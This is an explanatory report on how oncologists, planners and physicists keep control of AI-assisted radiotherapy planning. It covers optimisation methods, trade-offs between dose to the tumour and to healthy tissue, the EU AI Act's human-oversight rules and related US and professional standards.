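# Clinician control of AI-assisted treatment planning: steering, preference learning and oversight

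## What does the optimiser decide in a treatment plan, and what is left to the clinician?

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013), a review of the mathematics behind planning, reports that it is used in about two-thirds of cancer treatments. The central difficulty is that some of the dose always reaches nearby healthy tissue, so every treatment is a compromise between giving the tumour a high dose and sparing the tissue around it.

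A treatment plan is the full set of machine settings, or of source positions and times, that determines the dose a patient receives. An optimiser is software that searches for plans that score well on stated objectives. Clinicians set those objectives and decide whether the resulting plan is fit to use. "Clinician" here includes people in several jobs. The radiation oncologist is the physician who prescribes the treatment and is responsible for it. The planner, often a dosimetrist (a specialist in designing plans), operates the optimiser. The medical physicist checks that the plan is accurate and that the machine can deliver it, and sometimes does the planning too. These people have different powers, so it matters a good deal which of them makes each choice.

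### Two ways to deliver the dose

In external-beam radiotherapy, the more common form, a machine outside the body sends beams through the patient from several angles. Metal leaves block parts of each beam for some of the time, which makes the beam stronger in some places than in others. The planning software divides each beam into small squares (beamlets) and the patient's scan into small cubes (voxels). Craft gives typical sizes of about 10,000 beamlets and a million voxels. The optimiser chooses the list of beamlet intensities, *x*. If the matrix *D* holds the dose that each beamlet deposits in each voxel per unit of intensity, the dose to the patient is *d* = *Dx*.

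Brachytherapy puts the radiation source inside the body. In high-dose-rate (HDR) brachytherapy, a small, strong source travels through hollow applicators or needles that the oncologist has placed in or beside the tumour, and pauses at a series of points called dwell positions. A longer pause means a higher dose nearby. The dose calculation has the same form, *d* = *Gt*, where *t* is the list of pause lengths and *G* holds the dose per second from each position to each voxel. There are far fewer numbers to choose. In *The versatility of evolutionary intelligent tri‐objective treatment planning for cervical cancer brachytherapy*, Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) worked with an average of 88 dwell positions.

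Those intensities and pause lengths are what the optimiser decides. Nearly everything it needs in order to decide them comes from people.

### From scan to approval

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), a minimum standard from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, describes the usual sequence for an external-beam plan. The oncologist orders a planning scan, normally a CT, and writes a prescription that specifies the site, the total dose and the number of sessions, or fractions, it is divided into.

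Next, the oncologist outlines the tumour visible on the scan, then a larger volume that includes likely microscopic spread. A further margin allows for movement and imperfect positioning. The resulting volume is the target, which is meant to receive the prescribed dose. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, used a margin of 3 mm for brain tumours and 8 mm for the prostate region, reduced to 4 mm at the back, where the rectum lies. Someone must also outline the organs at risk, meaning healthy tissue near the target whose dose should be kept low. The oncologist may delegate that task and the final margin to the planner, but must approve every outline.

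AI is used more routinely for outlining than for any other step. *ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 volunteers from the profession, who were probably keener than average. Of the 68 who used AI, 88% used it for outlining and only 24% for treatment planning. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) covered eight English hospital departments and found that 16% of AI-drawn sets of organ outlines needed no edits and another 64% needed only minor ones. Oncologists had reviewed all of the manual outlines, but they were the first to review only 38% of the AI-drawn ones, while dosimetrists were first for 43%. The oncologist is still responsible for all the outlines and for the plan, according to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026), which reports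 on five English cancer centres.

The optimiser assumes the outlines are correct, so any outlining mistake carries through into the plan. Such mistakes, or at least disagreements, are common. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (2022) reports that when one department began daily peer review of prescriptions and outlines before planning, 28% of cases needed some change.

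The planner then turns the oncologist's written wishes into objectives the software can score, runs the optimiser, checks the result, adjusts and reruns it. Craft writes that in hard cases the planner and physician go back and forth until the plan is satisfactory or time runs out. If the plan cannot meet the stated goals, Xia and colleagues require the planner to agree a compromise with the oncologist and record it.

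The oncologist must review and accept the plan, and a physicist must check it before the first fraction. At the department described in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan* (2020), the software blocks treatment until both have signed. The physicist mostly looks for integrity errors, such as a plan built on the wrong scan or a dose that disagrees with the prescription. The oncologist judges whether the plan strikes the right balance between treating the tumour and sparing the bladder, and in many cases nobody else will consider that question.

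In brachytherapy, the team does the same jobs within a day. After inserting the applicator, they scan the patient, trace the source's path through each channel in the planning software, plan the treatment, and have a second trained person check the work. *AAPM medical physics practice guideline 13.a* (Richardson, Baghwala and colleagues, 2025) puts one common cervical procedure at six to seven hours from implant to release, and cites a study in which planning alone averaged two and a quarter hours. The patient waits with the applicator in place, in some hospitals under anaesthetic, which makes it hard for the team to compare plans at leisure.

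### Dose-volume metrics

Clinicians can't weigh a million voxel doses individually, so they use dose-volume metrics, numbers that summarise the dose to one structure. The two main ones in cervical brachytherapy are V700 and D2cc. V700 is the share of the target that receives at least 700 centigray (cGy, a hundredth of the standard unit of absorbed dose). A common prescription for one fraction is 700 cGy. D2cc is the lowest dose in the 2 cubic centimetres of an organ that receive the most radiation. Computing it for the bladder means ranking the bladder's voxels from highest to lowest dose, counting down until their volumes add up to 2 cubic centimetres, and taking the dose of the last one.

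Each metric usually has an aim, the value a clinician hopes to reach, and a limit, the value that must not be crossed. *ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026), a planning system that clinicians direct by moving aims and limits, starts with an aim of 513 cGy and a limit of 601 cGy for the bladder's D2cc. For target coverage, the aim is 95% and the limit is 90%. *CT Angiography-Guided Needle Insertion for Interstitial Brachytherapy in Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer* (2024) allows a plan to cross even a limit in special cases, with a detailed written explanation.

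D2cc does not show where in the bladder the highest dose falls, and no dose-volume metric measures cure or side effects, which are what patients care about. Craft would have preferred functions that predict those outcomes, but found the clinical data too thin to support them. The exact metrics are also hard to optimise, because their formulas have jumps and bends that fast methods can't handle, so most optimisers work on smoother substitutes, as Dickhoff and colleagues point out. The best available plan on the substitute can therefore be slightly worse than the best on the metric itself.

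### Pareto-optimal plans and the trade-off surface

With several metrics, there is rarely one best plan, but a plan can be discarded if another *dominates* it. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every listed objective and better on at least one. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no achievable plan dominates it, so improving it on one listed objective means making it worse on another. The set of all Pareto-optimal plans for one patient is the trade-off surface, and it is typically infinite.

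An optimiser can find points on this surface. One common method gives each objective *f*ₖ a preference weight *w*ₖ, which sets how much that objective counts, and minimises the sum of *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*d*). Different weights lead to different plans. The mathematics does not determine the weights, because how much bladder dose to accept for another percentage point of tumour coverage is a medical judgement.

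Chen and colleagues list ten plans that their system generated for one patient with cervical cancer. The table below shows four of them, with doses rounded to the nearest cGy. The last three rows cover possible hot spots, which are regions near the target where the dose could reach at least twice the prescription.

| Metric | Aim / limit | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
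| Target coverage (V700) | 95% / 90% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| Bladder D2cc | 513 / 601 | 482 | 491 | 450 | 439 |
| Rectum D2cc | 352 / 464 | 338 | 370 | 314 | 308 |
| Bowel D2cc | 411 / 464 | 462 | 466 | 419 | 406 |
| Cervix D2cc | 800 / 1,600 | 1,119 | 1,092 | 1,025 | 1,035 |
| Needle region D2cc | 800 / 1,600 | 922 | 1,084 | 896 | 891 |
| Vaginal mucosa D2cc | 800 / 1,600 | 819 | 1,373 | 805 | 784 |

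In the first four rows, plan A covers more of the target than plan B and gives less dose to the bladder, the rectum and the bowel. B's bowel dose is also just over the limit. A therefore dominates B on these four metrics, and an optimiser that used only these metrics could discard B. B is the only one of the ten plans that another plan dominates in this way.

Including the hot spots brings the comparison to seven metrics. B is also worse than A around the needles and much worse in the vaginal mucosa, where its dose is two-thirds higher. But its cervix dose is about 2.5% lower, so A no longer dominates it. No other plan in the table dominates B on these seven metrics either.

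So "optimal" always means "optimal on this list of objectives". Few oncologists would pick B, because its one gain is tiny compared with its drawbacks, yet it still counts as optimal on the longer list. Adding objectives makes it easier for a plan to count as optimal, since it has to beat each alternative on only one of them. Leaving objectives out is more dangerous, because the optimiser will then allow any amount of dose to whatever nobody thought to measure.

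An earlier version of Dickhoff and colleagues' optimiser produced plans that beat every aim in EMBRACE-II, the leading international protocol for cervical brachytherapy, but clinicians still judged them unacceptable because of where the dose went. The developers had to work with hospital teams in Leiden and Amsterdam to write further aims, such as keeping high doses inside the target. They then tried four versions of the longer list on six patients. With three of the versions, a panel of two oncologists, a physicist and a radiation therapy technologist found at least one acceptable plan for every patient. The lists partly reflect tradition. Many clinicians want a pear-shaped dose around the applicator, which has decades of successful treatment behind it but no clinical study proving that it is better.

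Even a perfect list would leave a choice between plans. Moving from A to C lowers coverage by 1.5 percentage points and the bowel dose by 43 cGy. Moving from C to D lowers coverage by another 1.6 points and the bowel dose by another 13 cGy, which brings the bowel dose under its aim. All three plans meet every limit, and the best one depends on this patient's tumour, her bowel and which risks she would rather take.

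### Clinician control

In principle the oncologist makes that choice, but in ordinary practice the planner has often already made it. Müller and colleagues describe a workflow in which planners work through the trade-offs and the physician first sees the dose distribution when the finished plan arrives for approval. The physician can then only approve or reject it. They say the review takes roughly five minutes for a prostate plan and ten for a brain tumour, and prostate plans mostly pass at the first attempt.

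A signature at the end is therefore a limited measure of who is in charge. A fuller measure is clinician control, which is the ability to set limits, direct the search, see real alternatives, detect a bad plan and refuse it. Setting limits means fixing the values a plan must not cross, which is possible only for structures that someone has outlined and listed. Directing the search means asking the optimiser for, say, a lower bowel dose and getting a plan that reflects the request. Alternatives are real when they differ in ways that matter to the patient, as plans A and C do, so a near-copy of A doesn't count. Detecting a bad plan takes enough information, time and skill to notice a fault, including one that none of the listed metrics would reveal.

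A clinician can have some of these abilities without the others. An oncologist who receives one finished plan has set the limits and can refuse the plan, but sees no alternatives, and the planner has directed the search. In brachytherapy, refusing the plan also means starting the search again while the patient lies waiting with the applicator in place.

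## Why keep a clinician in charge, and what do the rules require?

Clinician control takes time, and patients are already waiting for treatment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI Radiotherapy Planning* (2026), which features scientists from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes technology that may produce a plan in under a second and could cut waits from weeks to days. Staff shortages, payment systems and missing infrastructure would still cause delays. Even so, if a clinician spends an hour on a plan that software can produce in a second, the extra time needs to be justified. There are several arguments for keeping a clinician in charge, but they don't all support giving control to the same clinician or granting the same powers.

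### Facts the optimiser doesn't have

The patient's age, her earlier surgery and the radiation she received ten years ago affect the plan only if someone turns them into an aim or a limit. Tissue that has already had a high dose may tolerate less of a second one, so a plan that keeps the bladder well under its usual aim could still be wrong for a woman whose bladder received radiation before.

Some evidence on this comes from a related decision, the choice of treatment. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between ChatGPT 5.0 and one hospital's cancer team on 599 consecutive patients with gynaecological cancers. The model's staging matched the team's in 77% of cases. Its recommendations differed from the team's in 8.2% of cases for chemotherapy and 6.8% for targeted drugs. Disagreements over surgery and drug treatment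 were most pronounced for ovarian and cervical cancers that had come back, where patients have the most history to take into account. However, the model had only written summaries, and the comparison measured agreement with the team rather than patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the model or the team was right.

The obvious reply is that the software could be given the missing facts, since it can read the patient's age and earlier treatment from hospital records. The human planner may not know that history either. Automated plans can match or beat manual ones, and human planners vary in skill, so a patient might do better with a consistent program than with whichever planner is on shift.

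This reply weakens the argument, and will weaken it further as software reads more of the record. But someone still has to notice when an unlisted factor matters, as clinicians did when they rejected the plans from Dickhoff and colleagues' earlier optimiser.

### Whose trade-off is it?

Even if the software had every relevant fact, someone would still have to set the preference weights. Better data would help predict the consequences of each choice, but two people who agree on the consequences can still disagree about which they would rather face. One patient might accept a higher risk of lasting bladder trouble for slightly better odds of a cure, and another might not.

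An oncologist's training doesn't make his or her values the right ones, which seems like an argument for asking the patient. If two oncologists weigh the same risks differently, the treatment depends on who is on duty. Fixed preference weights would at least treat similar patients alike.

However, fixed weights also reflect the values of the developer or committee that chose them without meeting the patient. The oncologist can talk to her about what she fears most and choose accordingly. The argument from values therefore supports the oncologist as the patient's representative, provided that they have this conversation. It does not support the common arrangement in which a planner who has never spoken to her settles the trade-offs before the oncologist sees anything.

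### Wrong inputs

If an outline misses part of the tumour, the software can report excellent coverage of the wrong volume, and changing the weights won't fix the error. A clinician who looks at the scan might notice the missing part.

But clinicians make many of these mistakes themselves. The changes that daily peer review prompted in one department are good evidence for a second check, but weaker evidence for giving one clinician control of the search, because a colleague or a separate program that compares outlines with past cases could do the checking. A check also helps only if the reviewer finds the errors, which isn't guaranteed.

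### Someone has to answer for the result

Gallagher and Blakely (2026), in *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI*, argue that physicians should stay in charge because they are accountable. Blakely, an oncologist and chief medical officer of the Community Oncology Alliance, a US body, thinks that any high-stakes order should wait until a physician has reviewed it and clicked the button, because the physician's name and licence are attached to it: "If my name is on an order, it's my responsibility". She offers this as a strong personal conviction and cites no studies. Her position leaves plenty of room for AI to help with records, documentation and advice.

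The physician risks taking the blame for a plan while having very little power over it. In the workflow that Müller and colleagues describe, the oncologist signs a plan without having seen another option, and if the plan harms the patient, that signature makes the oncologist easy to blame. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight in general as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at it.

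This is a strong objection, but only to oversight that gives the clinician too little power. The hospital can answer it by giving the oncologist more power over the plan, or the law can put more of the responsibility on others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some of it to manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, so a patient injured by defective planning software can seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The oncologist still owes the patient proper care. If the software produced a bad plan and the oncologist approved it, a court may have to decide how much each contributed.

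### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The provider, here the company that makes the planning software, has to do most of the work. The hospital is the "deployer".

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, begins with a general requirement that providers design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A rushed approval at the end of a long clinic is surely foreseeable, though a regulator may or may not consider it misuse.

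The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The article then sets out five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to spot faults and unexpected behaviour. For a planner, this might mean knowing that the developers never tested the software on patients with metal hip implants.
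- Remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely, or over-rely, on the output automatically.
- Interpret the output correctly. An oncologist who sees a good bladder D2cc without a map of the dose could misread the plan.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the legal basis for refusing a plan.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar. This fits planning awkwardly. Stopping an optimiser halfway through a search is harmless, because the danger comes later, when the machine delivers the dose.

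The Act requires two competent people to confirm certain results separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It has no such rule for radiotherapy plans.

The AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that responsibility for reducing the bias is split unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for people overseeing the system to be aware of the bias, but the hospital, as deployer, controls much of what encourages over-reliance, such as how many plans an oncologist reviews in an afternoon. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time, unless "support" includes it. Awareness alone is also not enough, because an oncologist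 can understand automation bias and still approve a bad plan.

### When Article 14 will apply to planning software

No maker of planning software has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

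Even then, the duties will apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its capacity to infer how to produce outputs from the inputs it receives. Software that learns from past plans or clinicians' feedback should easily meet this definition, but a conventional optimiser that solves a fixed mathematical problem may not. Two products that look the same to an oncologist could therefore be subject to different duties.

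An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may avoid this classification, such as certain devices in the lowest class. Software that determines a radiation dose is very unlikely to be in that group. The amended Act also excludes components that serve only convenience or automation, unless their failure would endanger health. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the duties by selling automated planning as a convenience feature of a larger product.

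Three things could still narrow Article 14 or remove it for medical devices.

One is a grace period. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold a model of the software before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. Manufacturers update software often, so a lot will depend on which changes count as significant.

The European Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives protection equal to or better than the AI Act's. Under a new power, it may then limit the matching duties in the Act, including those in Article 14, but it can't lower the overall level of protection.

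The third, a separate reform of device law, could go much further. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Section A, which include medical devices, but not to those in Section B. Parliament tried and failed to move medical devices to Section B through the Omnibus, but the Commission's device-law proposal of December 2025 would also move them there. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes that position as largely keeping the original proposal. A progress report from the Council of the EU put Parliament's own vote in early 2027. If the reform passes with this change and takes effect before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly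 to planning software.

Opponents and supporters disagree about whether the move would weaken safeguards. Health Action International's *Medical AI at risk*, written against Parliament's earlier attempt, argues that medical AI would keep the high-risk label without meaningful duties behind it. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations with a commercial interest in independent checks, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the industry's case that the move would keep the same oversight and safety checks but put them under device law, which already requires manufacturers to prove that their products are safe.

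The dispute is over whether the oversight duties will be copied into device law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that under the proposal the duties would apply only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B as well, but it requires the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028. A similar obligation for medical devices would address much of the critics' concern. Without one, the industry's assurance depends on the Commission choosing to adopt the further act.

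Hospitals and manufacturers have one general duty under the Act, which is to support their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to develop it. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates treatment-planning software as a medical device. Federal regulations list planning programs as possible parts of external-beam radiotherapy systems (21 CFR 892.5050) and of remote-controlled systems that deliver brachytherapy sources (21 CFR 892.5700). Both types of system are in Class II, the middle of three risk classes.

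FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), almost certainly doesn't change that. It explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a device under a law passed in 2016. To be excluded, a program has to meet four criteria. One is that it must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Planning software calculates dose from the patient's scan, so it appears to fail that criterion.

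Another criterion comes closer to clinician control than anything else in the guidance. As quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it requires software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on it. Planning software that worked this way would help oncologists a good deal. But the criterion is a condition for avoiding device regulation, which planning software can't avoid, so it doesn't oblige the makers of that software to explain anything.

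The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, although its text doesn't specifically mention AI.

### Professional standards

For now, professional standards affect how a particular plan is handled more than Article 14 does. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) sets minimum standards for checking plans, and they apply whether a person or a program produced the plan.

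The standards by Xia and colleagues and by Richardson and colleagues divide the checking sensibly, but the planner can still do all the searching for possible plans. In external-beam work, the planner is required to consult the oncologist only when a plan misses its goals, so a plan that meets them all can reach the oncologist without any discussion of alternatives.

The table compares the rules with the five parts of clinician control. The middle column describes Article 14 as it would apply from August 2028 if nothing changes.

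| Part of control | Article 14 | AAPM standards |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | No specific duty | Protected through the written prescription and agreed compromises |
| Direct the search | Only a power to intervene or stop | Left to local practice; the planner may do it alone |
| See real alternatives | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Detect a bad plan | Protected through duties on understanding, monitoring, interpretation and automation bias | Protected through review by the oncologist and the physicist |
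| Refuse the plan | Protected | Protected, since the oncologist must accept the plan |

The FDA criterion on independent review would belong in the "detect" row, but it has no column because it doesn't bind planning software.

Under the plain wording of Article 14, a manufacturer could comply with software that produces a single plan, displays it clearly, warns about automation bias and lets the oncologist reject it. A regulator could perhaps read more into the general duty of effective oversight. A hospital could meet the AAPM standards with the same software. Whether the oncologist can also ask for a lower bowel dose and compare the results depends on what the manufacturer builds and how much time the hospital allows.

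## How does a clinician steer an optimiser that does not learn?

An optimiser that does not learn carries no feedback over from one patient to the next. If an oncologist rejected plans last week because the bowel dose was too high, this week's plans will have the same fault until someone changes the settings. Some newer systems infer preferences from a clinician's feedback, but with the established methods the clinician has to state them explicitly, as weights, caps on organ doses or a ranked list, or by moving sliders.

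An invented patient makes the four methods easier to compare. Her plan has only two objectives: *u*, the percentage of the target that misses the prescribed dose, and *b*, the bladder dose in cGy. Suppose the lowest bladder dose that any plan can achieve for a given *u* is

*b* = 400 + 160/*u*, with *u* between 1 and 10.

That curve is her trade-off surface. At one end, 99% of the target gets the prescribed dose and the bladder gets 560 cGy. At the other, coverage drops to 90% and the bladder gets 416 cGy. Plans for real patients have more objectives, and nobody knows the surface in advance.

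### Changing the weights

The traditional method is to adjust the preference weights in a weighted sum by trial and error. With a weight of *w* on the target, the optimiser minimises

*w* × *u* + (1 − *w*) × *b*/10.

Dividing the bladder dose by ten puts the two numbers on a similar scale. Substituting the curve for *b* and setting the derivative to zero gives *u* = 4√((1 − *w*)/*w*). The table shows the results as the planner raises *w* in equal steps.

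| Weight on target | Coverage | Bladder dose (cGy) | Rise from previous step (cGy) | Bladder dose accepted for one more point of coverage (cGy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.0% | 440 | – | 10 |
| 0.6 | 96.7% | 449 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 97.4% | 461 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 480 | 19 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 98.7% | 520 | 40 | 90 |

The last step adds more than four times as much bladder dose as the first. The weight *w* sets a limit on how much extra bladder dose is allowed for one more point of coverage, shown in the last column. This limit depends on the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*), which rises more and more steeply as *w* approaches 1. The optimiser keeps adding coverage until the next point would exceed the limit. Where it stops depends on the shape of the patient's curve, so the same weights can give quite a different balance in the next patient.

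The trade-off between dose and coverage also depends on the units. Without the division by ten, a weight of 0.5 would allow only 1 cGy of extra dose per percentage point of coverage, and the optimiser would return a plan with 90% coverage.

Changing a weight does not always change the selected plan. If plans A, C and D from the cervical cancer example in the first section were the only ones available, and the same formula were applied to coverage and bowel dose, plan C would have the best score for every weight between about 0.45 and 0.74. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore have no effect, while raising it to 0.8 would switch to plan A and add 43 cGy to the bowel dose. Craft and Richter (2012), in *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning*, avoided weighted sums for this reason when they traced trade-offs through a small set of stored plans.

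With this method the planner sees one finished plan at a time and can change any weight, but can't ask for a particular bladder dose. Nor can the planner tell whether a better compromise exists without running the optimiser again. Craft adds that many of the objectives in these sums have no clear clinical meaning, and that planners can spend hours trying to remove one hot spot without making the rest of the plan worse.

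### Capping the dose to each organ

The epsilon-constraint method replaces the weights with caps, and takes its name from the Greek letter that stands for them. Chen and colleagues use it for cervical brachytherapy:

maximise coverage(*d*)
subject to dose*ₖ*(*d*) ≤ ε*ₖ* for each capped structure *k*, with *d* = *Gt* and *t* ≥ 0.

Here "coverage" and "dose" are smooth substitutes for V700 and D2cc. They are roughly the average doses in the coldest part of the target and the hottest part of each organ.

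For the invented patient, a bladder cap of 460 cGy gives 97.3% coverage, a cap of 470 cGy gives 97.7% and a cap of 480 cGy gives 98.0%. Equal steps in the cap now produce equal steps in bladder dose, and the clinician can see that the second 10 cGy increase adds less coverage than the first.

Caps can also produce plans that weights cannot. Suppose three plans score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two objectives, where lower is better. None dominates another. No choice of weights selects the middle plan, because its weighted average is always 6 and one of the other two always averages 5 or less. Capping either objective at 6 and minimising the other does select it. The problem arises only when the trade-off surface has a dent. Craft thinks dents caused by dose-volume metrics hardly matter in practice, but limits on the number of beams or leaf positions can cause more serious ones.

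The clinician sees the best coverage available under the current caps and can change any cap, using the same units as the protocol. If the caps are too tight, no plan can meet them all, and somebody has to decide which one to loosen. The basic formula also does not reward reducing a dose already under its cap, so an organ may get more radiation than necessary.

Each run gives only one plan, so mapping the whole surface this way takes many runs. Four possible caps for each of the bladder, rectum and bowel give 4³ = 64 combinations. Chen and colleagues also control three hot-spot regions, which, with four caps each, bring the total to 4⁶ = 4,096.

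### Ranking the goals in advance

The Erasmus group in Rotterdam takes most of these decisions before the patient arrives. Its software, Erasmus-iCycle, works from a "wish-list", which contains fixed limits and a ranked list of objectives, each with an aspiration level (an aim, in this report's terms). Van Haveren (2021), in *Automatic Configuration of Fast Automated Multi-Objective Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy*, describes the procedure:

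1. Minimise the top-ranked objective within the fixed limits.
2. Add 3% to the result. If that still meets the aim, cap the objective at the aim. If it doesn't, cap the objective at the result plus 3%. With an aim of 10 and a best possible value of 15, the cap is 15.45.
3. Keep that cap and repeat the process for the next objective, down to the end of the list.
4. Go through the list again in the same order, this time pushing each objective as low as the caps allow.

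The 3% protects against small numerical errors and leaves some room for lower-priority objectives. Craft calls the same idea a "slip factor". Without it, a trivial gain on the first objective could block a large gain on the second.

The ranking matters even when the plan can meet every aim. For example, the invented patient's plan can easily meet aims of 95% coverage and 513 cGy to the bladder. If coverage ranks first, the second pass raises coverage until the bladder dose reaches 513 cGy, which gives about 98.6% coverage. If the bladder ranks first, the result is 95% coverage with 432 cGy to the bladder. Both plans meet both aims and are Pareto-optimal, but their bladder doses differ by 81 cGy.

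The plans therefore depend heavily on who writes the list. The Erasmus team starts with a rough version and uses it to plan treatment for five to ten past patients. Oncologists, physicists and planning technologists review the plans and revise the list, repeating this until they find no more improvements. Each type of cancer needs its own list, which the software then applies unchanged to every new patient with that type of cancer.

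On the day, the oncologist sees one plan and can refuse it, but the method has no control for slightly reducing the bladder dose for an individual woman. The patient's preferences can influence the plan only if someone departs from the standard list.

This is again a choice between consistency and tailoring. Craft would give clinics tools for both and let them choose for each type of cancer. That seems sensible, since a routine prostate case and a second course of radiation raise different problems.

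Fixed rules also have a speed advantage. Van Haveren replaced the sequence of optimisations with a single one that approximates the same ranking. In 30 prostate patients, this cut the average computing time from 12.4 to 1.2 minutes, with plans of similar clinical quality. That could make it practical to replan while the patient waits for each day's treatment.

### Moving through a library with sliders

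The software can calculate a range of plans for clinicians to browse, instead of asking them to state their priorities first. *Interactive decision support in radiation therapy treatment planning* (Ehrgott and Winz, 2008) describes an early research tool of this kind. RaySearch's RayStation was the first commercial product to use the approach.

RaySearch's *Multi-Criteria Optimization in RayStation* describes three kinds of plan in the library. An anchor plan is the best possible for one objective, ignoring all the others. A balance plan gives every objective equal emphasis. Auxiliary plans fill in the parts of the surface that the anchor and balance plans represent badly.

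The sliders then blend the stored plans. If the library holds plans *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the plan on screen is

*x* = λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λₘ*x*ₘ,

where the shares λ are never negative and add up to 1. Dose is proportional to beam intensity, so the doses blend in the same way. A voxel that gets 40 gray (Gy, equal to 100 cGy) in one plan and 20 Gy in another gets 34 Gy in a 70/30 blend. This takes almost no computing, so the dose map can change as the clinician moves the slider.

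Craft and Richter write a slider move as a small optimisation problem. Let *P*ⱼₖ be the value of objective *k* in stored plan *j*. To improve objective *k*, the software chooses the shares that

minimise Σⱼ λⱼ*P*ⱼₖ
subject to Σⱼ λⱼ*P*ⱼᵢ ≤ *B*ᵢ for each objective *i* that has a bound.

Locking a slider sets the bound *B*ᵢ. The software then rules out every blend that would break this bound, which narrows the ranges of the other sliders. Without locks, improving one objective usually changes several others, because the same beams pass through several organs.

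Suppose the invented patient's library holds three plans, with coverage of 99%, 96% and 90% and bladder doses of 560, 440 and 416 cGy. The clinician locks the bladder dose at 460 cGy and raises coverage as far as possible. The best blend is five-sixths of the middle plan and one-sixth of the high-coverage plan. Averaging their values gives 96.5% coverage at 460 cGy, whereas the true surface allows 97.3%. The actual blend falls between the two, provided that the objectives are smooth and convex.

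Bokrantz and Miettinen (2015), in *Projections onto the Pareto surface in multicriteria radiation therapy optimization*, closed this gap by adding a final optimisation that searches for a plan at least as good as the blend on every objective. In one prostate case and one head and neck case, each planned with three delivery techniques, it lowered the mean dose to organs at risk by 3.1 Gy on average. Because a clinician might still dislike a plan that is better on every listed objective, they also tested a stricter version that protected the blend's dose-volume results. That version lowered the mean dose by 2.0 Gy.

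### How many plans does the library need?

More plans make the gaps smaller, but the number required can grow very quickly with the number of objectives. Schubert, Teichert and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy*, estimate that the number of plans required is proportional to δ^((1−*N*)/2), where *N* is the number of objectives and δ is the error the clinic will tolerate. At an error of 5%, every two extra objectives multiply the estimate by 20.

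Radiotherapy needs fewer plans than that, probably because many objectives rise and fall together. Bokrantz and Miettinen cite two studies with five to ten objectives, in which libraries of fewer than about 20 plans had errors above 10%, and getting below 5% took up to about 75 plans. Commercial systems set the number of plans with simple rules. Müller and colleagues used RayStation's default maximum of about 4*N* plans, while Eclipse, a rival system from Varian, calculates 3*N* + 1.

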